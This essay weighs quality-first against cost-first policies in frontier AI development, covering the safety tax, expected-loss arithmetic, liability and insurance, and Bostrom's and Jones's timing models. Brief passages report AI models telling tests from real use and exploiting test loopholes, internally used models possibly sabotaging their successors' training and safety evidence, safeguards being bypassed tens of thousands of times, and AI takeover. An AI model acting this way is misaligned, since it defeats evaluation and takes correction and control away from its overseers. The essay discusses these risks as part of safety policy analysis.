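# Quality First or Cost First in the Development of Transformative AI

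## What it means to put quality or cost first in AI development

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence whose effects on society would be at least comparable to those of the industrial revolution. The companies closest to building it are frontier developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which train the most capable AI models. Each has to decide how much time and money to spend on making a system safe and trustworthy before training, using or selling it. Some people hold that when a failure could be catastrophic and irreversible, this work should take priority over the schedule and the budget. Others answer that delay also does serious harm, and that a company that slows down alone falls behind less careful rivals.

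### Time, money and quality

Engineers have faced this choice for a long time. In *How it All Began*, Barnes (2006) recalls a course he designed in 1969 on controlling time and money in construction contracts. He wanted his students to see that they also had to deliver what the contract specified, so he drew a triangle with time, cost and quality at the corners and moved a coin around it on the overhead projector to show how the three trade off against each other. Project managers came to call this diagram the iron triangle.

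Time and cost are easier to pin down than quality, the third corner of the triangle. *What is the Iron Triangle, and how has it changed?*, a study of 109,804 records from 45 years of project-management research, found that time and cost consistently appear in the triangle, while researchers disagree about what else belongs there. A calendar is enough to measure time and a bank balance is enough to measure money, but quality needs a definition and a test before anyone can measure it. That makes quality the easiest of the three to cut without anyone noticing.

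For an AI model, quality begins with alignment, which means getting the system to act as its developers and users intend. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) reports that most alignment research looks only at behaviour, because scientists still know little about what coherent goals, if any, today's systems have. Quality also includes reliability, for which NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's risk framework, adopts an engineering definition: the system performs as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. Finally, a system should be secure against people who attack it, steal it or trick it into misbehaving. Security is currently weak, since entrants in one large competition found more than 60,000 ways past the safeguards of 19 commercial AI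 systems.

The last component is evidence that outsiders can check. A model can behave well and still lack this evidence, leaving nobody outside the company with grounds to believe that it behaves well. The components can also conflict. NIST warns that developers may have to give up some predictive accuracy for a model whose decisions people can interpret, and that trustworthiness is only as strong as its weakest part.

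### Two policies, and three strengths of one of them

Under a quality-first policy, work stops or waits until it meets a set standard of safety and trustworthiness, whatever the effect on schedule and budget. Under a cost-first policy, managers fix the schedule and budget, then fit safety work into what remains. A cost-first developer may still employ a large safety team, so spending on safety doesn't show which policy a company follows. The test is whether the company postpones a launch if a safety question is still open on the launch date. Both labels describe conduct rather than schools of thought, and one company can put quality first when it releases a model and cost first inside its own laboratory.

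"Quality first" can mean different things. The strictest version is an absolute veto, in which any credible, unresolved danger of catastrophe stops the work, whatever the benefits. For AI development as a whole, this comes close to a ban because, as *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (Hendrycks and Mazeika, 2022) points out, no real system reaches zero risk. A veto is workable on a small scale. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes one for training and testing. When automated monitors raise an alert of the highest priority, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

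A threshold is a milder approach. The developer sets a standard in advance, and once a system has met it, the developer may put speed first. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy models with "High" capability until it has sufficiently minimized the associated risks, and for "Critical" capability it requires safeguards during development as well. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) likewise committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that would keep the risk below acceptable levels. Much depends on who decides what "sufficiently" and "acceptable" mean, and on whether they can change the standard when it becomes inconvenient.

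The weakest version of putting quality first treats safety as a heavy weight in a trade-off. Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause if its safeguards were not ready, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts, but Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company explains in regular public reports whether, and why, it believes the benefits of its models justify the risks it has identified. Strictly speaking, weighing safety this way does not put quality first, since a large enough benefit can justify any risk. A heavy enough weight will usually lead to the same decisions as a threshold. The decisions are most likely to differ when the benefits of pressing on look largest, which is also when the temptation to do so is greatest.

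### Where a developer makes the choice

The choice first comes up before pretraining, the first, longest and most expensive stage of building a large model, in which the model learns from a huge body of data. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) says that training a frontier model often costs more than $100 million upfront. Starting early keeps costly chips in use and finishes the model sooner, but the model may pick up knowledge or habits that are hard to remove afterwards. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers filtered text about biological hazards out of the training data. The resulting model was more than ten times as resistant to learning that material later as models treated after pretraining. Such filtering is expensive, error-prone and slow to show results, so a team in a hurry has a strong incentive to skip it.

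Developers run evaluations before or after release to test what a model can do and how it behaves. Cutting them short before release lets a developer release a finished model sooner, but risks missing a dangerous ability. Developers also learn less than they used to from even a full set of tests. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in the test. More frequent testing isn't necessarily better, either. Anthropic once required a comprehensive assessment every three months, but extended the interval to six after finding that the pace pushed its teams towards frequent checks rather than thorough ones.

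A company can use a new model for its own coding and research long before the public knows about it. Putting the model to use quickly speeds up the rest of the company's work, including building the next model. Taken far enough, this becomes recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build more capable successors that then do the same. Tests run just before release come too late to catch problems that arise during internal use. Anthropic considers near-term sabotage most plausible from models used heavily inside AI companies, because these models have the opportunity to interfere with the training of their successors and with the evidence people use to judge safety.

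Releasing an AI system brings in revenue and users, and those users report faults that no laboratory would have found. Some developers therefore defend iterative deployment, which means releasing systems in steps and strengthening safeguards as problems appear in use. On this view, an early release can improve quality. The approach works only for mistakes that a company can reverse. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), copies spread and nobody can recall them.

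A developer's last chance to choose between quality and cost comes when it responds to a warning, and by then stopping is at its most expensive. In August 2026 OpenAI was dealing with an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and with early signs that its forthcoming Astra model might have reached the company's Critical level for cyberattack. It paused reinforcement learning, the training stage that rewards a model for success at tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment, and held back its largest planned run. OpenAI says its new security standards brought "great cost and delays" to its research. Carrying on would have avoided much of that, at the risk of training a model skilled at hacking behind defences that might not contain it.

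### The safety tax

Precautions like these carry a safety tax, which is the extra time or money that a safe version of a system needs, or the performance it loses, compared with an unsafe one. Many authors call much the same thing an "alignment tax". *Pop Culture Alignment Research and Taxes* traces the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, and credits the researcher Paul Christiano with popularizing the term.

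For example, OpenAI estimates that monitoring its models takes roughly 20% of the computing power that the monitored models use, though the share varies a lot with the work. At that rate, a job that needs $100 of computing costs $120 with monitoring. A rival that does not monitor can do the same job for $100, or a fifth more work for $120.

An alignment tax can take forms other than money. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* separates lost performance from the effort of doing the alignment work and the time it adds before release. The tax can even be negative. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions, and human raters preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) to GPT-3 without that training, which had 175 billion.

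Nobody knows how high the tax will be for transformative AI. Arbital's *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time* proposes that a careful project would take at least 50% longer than one that cuts every corner, or two years longer, whichever is less. It supports this with analogies, such as space probes that nobody can repair after launch and NASA software that cost a hundred times the usual amount per line. These make the figure plausible, but it is a guess based on engineering in general, not a measurement of AI. Some recent methods seem to carry a much lower tax. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that adding synthetic text to the training data improved alignment with only a marginal effect on general ability.

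An alignment tax figure means little unless the level of safety achieved is also given, since a low figure can come from a good method or a low safety standard. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) therefore measures the capability lost in bringing a model up to a fixed safety target. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) considers the extreme proposal to build nothing more advanced than the AI of 2010. Such systems could not cause a catastrophe, but many developers would reject the proposal because the tax is so high.

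### The three arguments

The case for putting quality first is based on the fact that some failures cannot be repaired. A carmaker that finds bad brakes in a model can recall it and learn from the mistake. But Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that if people lose control of a powerful AI system, they may have no ability to cope, and that a permanent disaster "cannot be tolerated even once". Putting cost first saves a limited amount of time and money, while the loss from such a disaster would fall on everyone. The catastrophe probability is the chance that developing an AI system ends in an irreversible disaster for humanity. On a simple expected-value calculation, even a small cut in this probability can justify a long wait. Hendrycks and Mazeika add that pressure to produce and compete leads teams to cut corners and ignore troubling signs, which is a reason to want a standard that teams cannot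 relax to meet a deadline.

The objection from delay is that waiting is dangerous too. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that about 170,000 people die every day, and argues that AI far beyond human ability could prevent many of these deaths by curing disease and reversing ageing. He compares developing such AI to operating on a heart patient who will die without risky surgery, whereas opponents compare it to Russian roulette. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but should not wait indefinitely. In his timing models, which count only the interests of people already alive, going ahead is often the better choice even when the probability of catastrophe is high.

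The objection from competition accepts that care is worth what it costs but denies that one company can afford it alone. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) count among the costs of responsible development the loss of first-mover advantages, such as market share and early access to scarce talent, data and hardware. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* argues that because customers can easily switch between AI models, even a 10% loss of performance from aligning a model might be prohibitive. Anthropic now gives a version of this objection as its reason for no longer promising to meet its full safety recommendations alone. It argues that if one developer paused and the others did not, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The strength of the objection depends on how valuable it is to be early. Askell and colleagues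 assume at least a moderate first-mover advantage, but acknowledge that latecomers do better in many markets.

### What could settle the dispute

These questions call for different kinds of evidence. Experiments will not settle whether a catastrophe would outweigh years of delay, because that depends on arithmetic and values. How long to wait depends on how fast safety work lowers the risk, a rate that timing models take as an input and cannot determine. The objection from competition is about behaviour, so it can be tested in more ways. Race models derive what self-interested developers would do under stated assumptions, experiments put real people in a similar position, and the conduct of AI companies shows what happens with real money at stake. The history of other high-risk industries and the record of testing under release deadlines provide evidence on whether extra time improves safety.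 Developers that have paused can supply figures for what a pause costs.

The probability of catastrophe is the hardest quantity to estimate. Nobody has seen transformative AI succeed or fail, so there are no cases to count and every estimate rests on judgment. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting "evidence dilemma" for governments: AI systems improve quickly while evidence about their risks arrives slowly, so acting early can lock in measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed.

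## The argument from extreme losses

Step by step, the case for putting quality first goes like this:

1. Transformative AI could cause a disaster that kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future.
2. Nobody could undo such a disaster, so nobody could learn from it and do better next time.
3. Extra care before training, using or releasing a system lowers the probability of the disaster.
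4. Extra care has a limited cost.
5. Developers should therefore keep taking extra care for as long as it reduces the expected loss by more than it costs.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) explain in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* why the loss could be larger than in earlier arms races. In those races, a country could fall behind its rival or stumble into war. A race to build AI far beyond human intelligence adds the danger that people lose control of their own future, whichever country is ahead.

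The claim that taking care leads to only limited losses is most plausible for short delays. A developer that waits a month gives up some revenue and some of its lead over rivals. Society also waits longer for whatever good the system would do, though much of that may come slowly anyway. The Stanford economist Charles Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that the tasks AI cannot yet do will hold back economic growth. These "weak links" may also make the dangers arrive sooner, because damage to a single one, such as the financial system, can cause serious harm.

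### Why it matters that nobody can undo the loss

Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, expect any AI takeover to be permanent, because AI's abilities would keep growing much faster than people's. Alignment would then have to work on the first critical attempt. Developers can still learn from smaller failures, as iterative deployment requires, so this requirement applies only to dangers that come without a survivable warning.

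Small risks also add up. Suppose each new model carries a 1% chance of permanent disaster. Over ten models the chance is almost 10%, and over a hundred it is 63%. A company can cover the loss from one failed product in a hundred with profits from the rest, but it cannot use the gains from ninety-nine safe models to make up for one that causes extinction.

Because such losses are permanent, launching too early is also harder to correct than launching too late. A developer that has waited too long can launch next month, but one that has launched too early cannot undo the launch, and any evidence that it should have waited comes too late to help.

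### The expected-loss rule

Let p₀ be the catastrophe probability if the developer keeps to its schedule, and p₁ the probability if it delays. Let L be the loss from a catastrophe and C the cost of the delay, both in dollars. Keeping to the schedule has an expected loss of p₀ × L. Delaying has an expected loss of p₁ × L, plus the certain cost C. Delay is the better choice when

p₁ × L + C < p₀ × L,

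which rearranges to

(p₀ − p₁) × L > C.

A delay is worthwhile when the reduction in the probability of catastrophe, multiplied by the loss L, exceeds the cost of the delay, C. The reduction must therefore exceed C ÷ L.

Under this rule, the level of risk matters less than how far a delay would lower it. If the risk is 20% and another month would leave it at 20%, the month is wasted. If the risk is 0.1% and another month would halve it, the month may be worth a great deal. If the first months of testing find the easiest faults, later months achieve less, and the developer should go ahead once the losses from another month's delay would outweigh the benefit of the lower risk.

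### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a month's delay costs a hypothetical developer $3.3 billion. If the developer counts only its own value of $1 trillion as the possible loss, the delay must cut the risk of that loss by about 0.33 percentage points to be worthwhile. If it instead counts 8 billion lives at $1 million each, the possible loss is $8,000 trillion, which is 8,000 times larger, so a cut of about 4 in 10 million is enough.

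A company and society will choose differently whenever the fall in risk lies between those two figures. If the month lowered the risk by 0.01 percentage points, or 1 in 10,000, that would be worth $800 billion to the world but only $100 million to the company, so the company would refuse to pay $3.3 billion for the month.

Limited liability widens the gap. Victims cannot claim shareholders' other wealth, so shareholders can lose no more than the value of the company, however much damage it does. A company with less to lose has even less reason to wait. A developer worth $100 billion would need a fall of 3.3 percentage points before the same delay paid for itself.

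The example favours delay in one respect, because it compares the world's loss with only the company's cost of waiting. Waiting also imposes a cost on the world, in deaths and lost benefits. If that cost were $3.3 trillion a month, a thousand times the company's, the delay would have to cut the risk by about 0.04 percentage points to be worthwhile for the world. That is still only one-eighth of the reduction the company needs.

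The people who run AI companies would also die in an extinction, so they have more at stake than the share price. Growiec and Prettner doubt that this is much protection. Judging by the public appearances and careers of political leaders and AI executives, they suspect that the people who will make the decision have exceptionally little fear of existential risk, though they have not measured this. Rivalry may weaken the protection further. In the model of *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the risk of a catastrophe that would hit all competitors equally does not affect when they deploy.

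### How much a society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates what society should pay if it counts its citizens' lives. As a starting point, Jones notes that the United States gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3%. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, so avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 for each person. That is more than annual GDP per person, which is about $85,000.

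In the model, a typical citizen divides income between consumption and reducing a one-time risk of extinction at the end of a ten-year period. The best share of income to spend on reducing the risk, s, satisfies

s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. The value of life is expressed as a multiple of yearly consumption. With cautious values of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, so society should spend nearly 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk.

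The full calculation gives a much larger figure. In the baseline, the risk is 1% if society spends nothing, and money can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. Future generations count for nothing. Society should then spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Changing one assumption at a time gives these results:

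| Assumption | Best yearly spending (% of GDP) |
|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8 |
| Risk starts at 0.5% instead of 1% | 8.3 |
| Money can remove a fifth of the risk instead of half | 5.9 |
| A year's GDP removes a fifth of the removable risk instead of half | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million instead of $10 million | 8.3 |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5 |

Jones also ran the model 10 million times with random values, including a starting risk between 0% and 2%. The optimal level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. It was zero in 33% of the runs, because the risk was very low or money did little to reduce it. One percent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones called the right number "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

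These results depend heavily on a guess about what the money would achieve. Nobody knows whether spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk or a hundredth of it. The 8.1% average depends on the ranges that Jones chose. The model also assumes that companies will develop AI anyway, so it covers spending on safety but not the choice to delay. It does show that, if the spending reduces risk effectively, a large budget can be justified without assuming a high risk or any concern for future generations.

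### Liability and insurance

A company would make the same choice as society if it had to pay for all the harm it caused. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025) explains that full liability would, under ideal conditions, lead a company to the efficient level of care, where one more dollar spent on precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. This is the same as applying the expected-loss rule to everyone's losses.

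Liability stops working when the harm exceeds what the company can pay. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof. If a company worth $1 trillion causes $10 trillion of damage, other people bear at least $9 trillion of it. A company that expects a government bailout has even less reason to be careful.

Insurance can help because the AI company pays premiums before any accident happens. Suppose, again for illustration, that a policy covers $5 trillion of damage and the insurer puts the chance of a full claim at 0.1% a year. The insurer must charge at least $5 billion a year to break even. If extra testing halves the chance, the premium can fall by $2.5 billion, and the company benefits from the testing that same year.

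However, an insured company has less to fear from an accident, a problem known as moral hazard. Insurers respond with deductibles, inspections and conditions of cover. According to Trout, some insurers have enforced safety codes and funded safety research, while others have underpriced risks to win customers or encouraged box-ticking. Trout recommends that governments require frontier AI developers to carry insurance aimed at catastrophic risks. They would buy it from a specialist insurer, ideally one that its customers own, and could not insure themselves through a subsidiary. Trout works for a company in the AI insurance business and so has an interest in this recommendation.

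Insurance cannot cover extinction, because no insurer could pay $8,000 trillion and nobody would be left to claim it. Liability and insurance can encourage precautions against disasters that people survive, but they help prevent extinction only where the same precautions guard against both. Governments have to address the remaining extinction risks beforehand, through rules or taxes. Jones raises the possibility of taxing the chips used for AI and spending the revenue on safety research.

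### A veto or a heavy weight?

If the loss is finite, the expected-loss rule supports a heavy weight but not an absolute veto. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, calculates how much risk society should accept if AI raises growth from 2% to 10% a year but carries a one-time chance of killing everyone. The answer depends on risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. With risk aversion close to 1, the highest acceptable risk is 35%. It falls to 4.9% at a risk aversion of 2, and to 1.9% at 3. If AI also halved the death rate, the limits at 2 and 3 would rise to 29% and 26.5%, because extra years of life keep their value better than extra consumption does.

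Growiec and Prettner reach much stricter limits. With 30% growth and a discount rate of 3% a year, they find that society should accept an extinction risk of up to 45% at a risk aversion of 1, but only 0.28% at 1.5 and about 0.001% at 2. Much of the difference comes from the value of life today in the two models. Jones sets a year of life at six times a year's consumption, in line with typical US values. The formulas in *The Economics of p(doom)* imply a multiple of several hundred at a risk aversion of 1.5, and tens of thousands at 2. Few people live as though they valued their lives that highly, so the 0.001% limit is probably too strict.

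Defenders of a veto can reply that these models treat a 10% chance of extinction like the death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse, which would lower the limits. Defenders can also point out that a fixed rule resists deadline pressure better than weighing gains against losses. That is a good reason for a veto where stopping sacrifices little and the danger is hard to judge in the moment, as with OpenAI's 30-minute limit for clearing an alarm. It is a weaker reason to stop AI development as a whole, which could mean giving up a great deal.

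### What if more time does not buy more safety?

Waiting achieves nothing if the risk stays the same, and it can make matters worse. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, separates the danger of each step to a more capable model from the danger of each month spent running existing models. A steady slowdown spreads the same steps over more months. It therefore adds to the monthly danger without removing any of the danger from the steps, unless developers use the time to learn how to make both safer. In Gan's model, a short pause lowers the total risk when

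safety knowledge gained × danger still ahead > danger of standing still.

Gan applies this to a scenario that begins with AI that fully automates software engineering and ends 18 months later with AI that beats top experts at virtually all mental work. At full speed, the risk of catastrophe is 75%. A month of safety research removes 8.3% of all later danger, so an early pause removes far more risk than it adds. After about 16 months, a pause raises the risk, because the current model is already dangerous and little later danger is left to reduce. Gan also finds that if safety research taught developers nothing, a rule that cut capability research from 50% to 7.7% of their computing power would raise the probability of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points.

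The scenario's inputs are largely judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk. Even so, Gan identifies a real weakness in any policy that equates going slowly with being careful. The best reply is that quality first means doing safety work and waiting only as long as that work takes. In the same scenario, a 12-month pause at the start cuts the risk from 75% to 15% if developers move their research computing power to safety. Experiments also directly support some precautions, such as filtering biological hazards out of the training data. If safety work could not lower the risk at all, developers would have to decide whether to build the system, and the limits that Jones calculates would apply to the whole risk.

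### Do tiny probabilities prove too much?

If a fall in extinction risk of 4 in 10 million justifies a month's delay, anyone who can imagine a remote route to extinction could demand another month, and then another. Counting future generations makes the problem worse. If the loss were a thousand times larger, a fall of 4 in 10 billion would be enough, and if it were infinite, any fall would justify the delay.

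Giving great weight to the distant future also makes the results highly sensitive to assumptions about medicine. Jones applies this weighting to AI that brings unlimited consumption, with a risk aversion of 3, and finds that society should accept an extinction risk of at most 0.9%. If AI also halves the death rate, the limit rises to 91%.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept part of the objection. They argue that an appeal to the distant future goes too far, because it would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, and that democratic governments cannot use it to guide policy. But they consider the appeal unnecessary, because standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes. Jones's baseline supports them in the case of AI, since it places no value on future generations.

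The probabilities experts give for existential risk from AI are not tiny, either. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate was 5% or 10%, depending on the question. If the risk is 5%, a month's work needs to remove only one five-hundredth of it to produce the fall of 0.01 percentage points in the worked example. But nobody could tell a fall of 4 in 10 million from zero or from a slight rise. Developers can reasonably ignore effects that small and ask which danger a proposed delay would reduce, and how. This test rules out an endless series of extra months but still allows delays with a specific purpose.

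### Acting on disputed probabilities

Estimates of the risk vary widely. Gan compares the AI Futures Project's 75% with another forecasting group's 25% for a takeover by misaligned AI by 2100, and with medians of 5% to 10% from surveys of researchers. These figures cover different events and periods, but that explains only part of the gap. Closer analysis of a particular system may not produce a reliable number either. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, studied a small part of an argument that a model posed no unacceptable risk of cyberattack. That part had only seven components, yet a developer would have to be 99.3% confident in each to be 95% confident in the conclusion. Several independent arguments for the same claim might justify more confidence.

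One way to combine the estimates is to average them, giving more weight to people with better records. A minority can then have a large influence. Suppose nine out of ten advisers believe that a month's delay would achieve nothing, and the tenth believes that it would lower the risk by 0.1 percentage points. With equal weights, the average reduction is 0.01 points, which is still worth $800 billion in the worked example. An adviser who thinks that delay would raise the risk has just as much influence in the other direction, which is a reply to critics who may object that averaging lets the most frightened adviser decide.

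A more cautious approach is to choose a plan that works under every assumption that nobody can rule out. Gan calculates what this would cost if the plan must keep the danger below a monthly limit and delay development by no more than a year. If regulators know that safety research is at least as productive as the scenario assumes, the cheapest plan of the type Gan studies costs customers 4.1% of the value of AI services over five years. If the research might be only 69% as productive, the cost rises to 13%. If it might be less than 57% as productive, no plan can meet both limits. Better evidence about the productivity of safety research would therefore save money and reduce risk.

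Sometimes people can make a decision without settling the dispute. In the worked example, they might disagree by a factor of 100 about the effect of a month's delay, from 0.001 to 0.1 percentage points. Anywhere in that range, the delay is justified for the world but not for the company, so whose losses count matters more here than which estimate is right. But if waiting costs the world $3.3 trillion a month, the break-even point is 0.04 percentage points, which is inside the range, so the world's decision does depend on which estimate is right.

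## Models of what waiting costs

The expected-loss rule requires an estimate of the loss from waiting. If advanced AI could cure disease and reverse ageing, most of that loss would be deaths that an earlier launch might have prevented. Several models weigh these deaths against the risk of catastrophe. Their results range from launching at once to waiting for decades or longer, mainly because they differ in whose losses they count and in how they assume AI would benefit people.

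### Launching now or never

Bostrom compares superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) to heart surgery. A patient who refuses the operation runs a small risk of dying every day, and these risks add up. The operation carries a much larger risk on a single day but may add many years of life. Refusing it is therefore different from refusing to play Russian roulette, where a person loses nothing by declining.

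Bostrom's simplest model has two options, launching now and never launching. People alive today have 40 years left on average. After a successful launch, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives them roughly 1,400 more years. After a failed launch, everyone dies at once. If x is the catastrophe probability, launching raises life expectancy when

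(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 97%. Even at a risk of 97%, people would have 42 years left on average, because a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certain 40.

This result depends mainly on the 1,400-year figure. If a successful launch gave people only 60 years, the limit would fall to 33%. The model also assumes that everyone receives the new medicine. If only one person in a hundred received it and the rest kept their 40 years, the limit would be about 25%.

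One reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the model gives the same result for a launch that is certain to kill 97% of people and lengthen the lives of the rest, a trade most people would find appalling. Bostrom replied that the model only calculates when life expectancy rises, and that calling such a risk "acceptable" would be misleading.

### Waiting for the risk to fall

In Bostrom's next model, safety research lowers the probability of catastrophe by a fixed percentage each year. A risk that starts at 20% and falls by 10% a year is 18% after one year and 16.2% after two. Each year, 1 in 40 of the people still alive die, so the average remaining life stays at 40 years. The best launch date is the one that gives people alive today the longest life expectancy.

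The table shows the best delay for four starting risks. The second column shows how low the risk must be before launching is better than waiting. It is calculated from the formula in the paper's Appendix A.

| Yearly safety progress | Launch once risk is at or below | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97% | No delay | No delay | No delay | No delay |
| 1% | 69% | No delay | No delay | No delay | 14.3 years |
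| 10% | 19% | No delay | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 3.4% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 1.0% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

Both very slow and very fast progress in reducing risk favour an early launch. With a starting risk of 50%, the best delay is zero if the risk falls by 1% a year, 9.4 years if it falls by 10%, and 1.7 years if it falls by 90%. Very slow progress removes too little risk each year to make up for the people who die during the wait, while very fast progress soon leaves little risk to remove. The longest delays occur when progress is slow and the starting risk is extreme. If the risk starts at 99% and falls by 0.1% a year, the best delay is 58 years.

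### The break-even condition

A simple rule lies behind these delays. Let P be the catastrophe probability today, d the share of people who would die during a year of waiting, and f the fall in the catastrophe probability over that year. If the launch happens today, each person has a chance of 1 − P of reaching the long life. If it happens a year later, each person must first survive the year, and the launch must then succeed. Waiting is better when

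(1 − d) × (1 − P + f) > 1 − P.

Because d and f are both small, their product hardly matters, and the condition simplifies to

f > d × (1 − P).

Waiting is therefore worthwhile as long as the probability of catastrophe falls each year by more than the yearly death rate multiplied by the chance of success. The chance of success matters because someone who dies during the delay loses a long life only if the launch would have worked.

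About 170,000 people die each day worldwide, or about 62 million a year, which is 0.76% of some 8.2 billion people. To offset these deaths, a year's wait must reduce the risk by about 0.76 percentage points when the risk is low, and by 0.61 points when it is 20%. With Bostrom's death rate of 1 in 40, or 2.5% a year, the required reductions are 2.5 and 2.0 points.

The two death rates differ because the risk of dying rises steeply with age. A constant death rate has to be 2.5% to produce an average of 40 remaining years across young and old people, but the actual rate is much lower today and will rise as the people now alive grow older. For a delay of a few years, 0.76% is more accurate, so Bostrom's model overstates the deaths roughly threefold.

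This greatly changes the best delay. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, so the first year of waiting removes 2 percentage points. At Bostrom's death rate, that barely justifies the wait, and the best delay is 8 months. At today's death rate, it is more than three times the reduction needed to justify waiting. Waiting would remain worthwhile until the risk had fallen to about 7%, which takes around ten years, or slightly less because the death rate would rise in the meantime.

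Appendix A of the paper leads to almost the same rule. Setting the slope of its life-expectancy formula to zero gives

f = d × (1 − P) − 0.07 points.

The extra term, 1/1,400, is the value of a year of ordinary life lived while waiting, as a fraction of the value of the long life at stake. It lengthens the wait in the 20% example from 5 months to 8. Bostrom's table contains a misprint, which a reader on LessWrong noticed. For a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the table lists a delay of 14.3 years, but the formula gives 31.4.

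A break-even point of 0.76 points a year is about 0.06 points a month, not far from the 0.04 points in the previous section's worked example once it included what the world loses by waiting.

### Discounting, quality of life and priority to the worst off

Some people value a year of life less the further away it is. If they discount future years at 3% a year, 1,400 more years are worth about 33 years of life now, and 40 more years about 18. A successful launch then gives people less than twice what they already have, and the limit in the now-or-never model falls from 97% to 44%.

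A better quality of life after the launch has the opposite effect. Bostrom also assumes that extra years matter less to people who already expect many, since few people would stake their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. The table adds these assumptions one at a time, with safety progress set at 10% a year.

| Assumptions | Best delay, starting risk 20% | Best delay, starting risk 50% |
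|---|---|---|
| Basic model | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Future years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
| Life after launch is also twice as good | No delay | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also matter less in a long life | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

A better life after the launch can shorten the best delay only so far. Even if that life were infinitely good, the best delay for a starting risk of 50% would still be about 3.6 years, because people would want the best possible chance of reaching it. The effect of discounting can also reverse. If life after the launch is twice as good, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% cuts the best delay for a 50% starting risk from 7.7 years to 5.7, because impatient people want the better life sooner.

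The best launch date also differs from person to person. Someone aged 20 can wait ten years for safer AI, but someone aged 85 would probably die first. People who are poor, ill or unhappy have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one. Bostrom concludes that a society which prioritizes the worst off should launch earlier, though he does not calculate by how much.

This conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. Some people hold that anyone who reaches about 70 has had a full life, and that dying before then is the real misfortune. On that view the young have the stronger claim, and they do better if society waits. Bostrom rejects this view, citing a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over. More than two-thirds of them would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. The study is good evidence that old people value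 their lives, but the researchers did not ask the patients whether they would risk their grandchildren's lives to extend their own. Bostrom expects concern for family to roughly cancel out, since young people also want their parents and grandparents to live.

### Moving fast, then pausing briefly

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after a system capable of superintelligence exists but before anyone deploys it widely. Researchers could then test the actual system instead of weaker predecessors and use its abilities to speed up their own work. In half of his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first 3.6 months, 25% a year for the next 12 months, 5% a year for the next five years, and 2% a year after that.

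If the risk is 20% when the system is ready, pausing for 1.3 years lowers it to about 10.5%. Another year would lower it by only about half a percentage point. Under the break-even rule, that extra year would have to lower the risk by about 2.2 points at Bostrom's death rate, or 0.7 at today's, so the pause should end after 1.3 years.

Because research on the finished system is so productive, it can be better to reach that stage sooner. Bostrom's advice is to finish the system quickly and then pause before launch, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one scenario, the system is five years away, and safety research lowers the risk by 5% a year until then. If the risk starts at 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years if possible, pause for 1.3 years, and launch 3.7 years earlier than planned.

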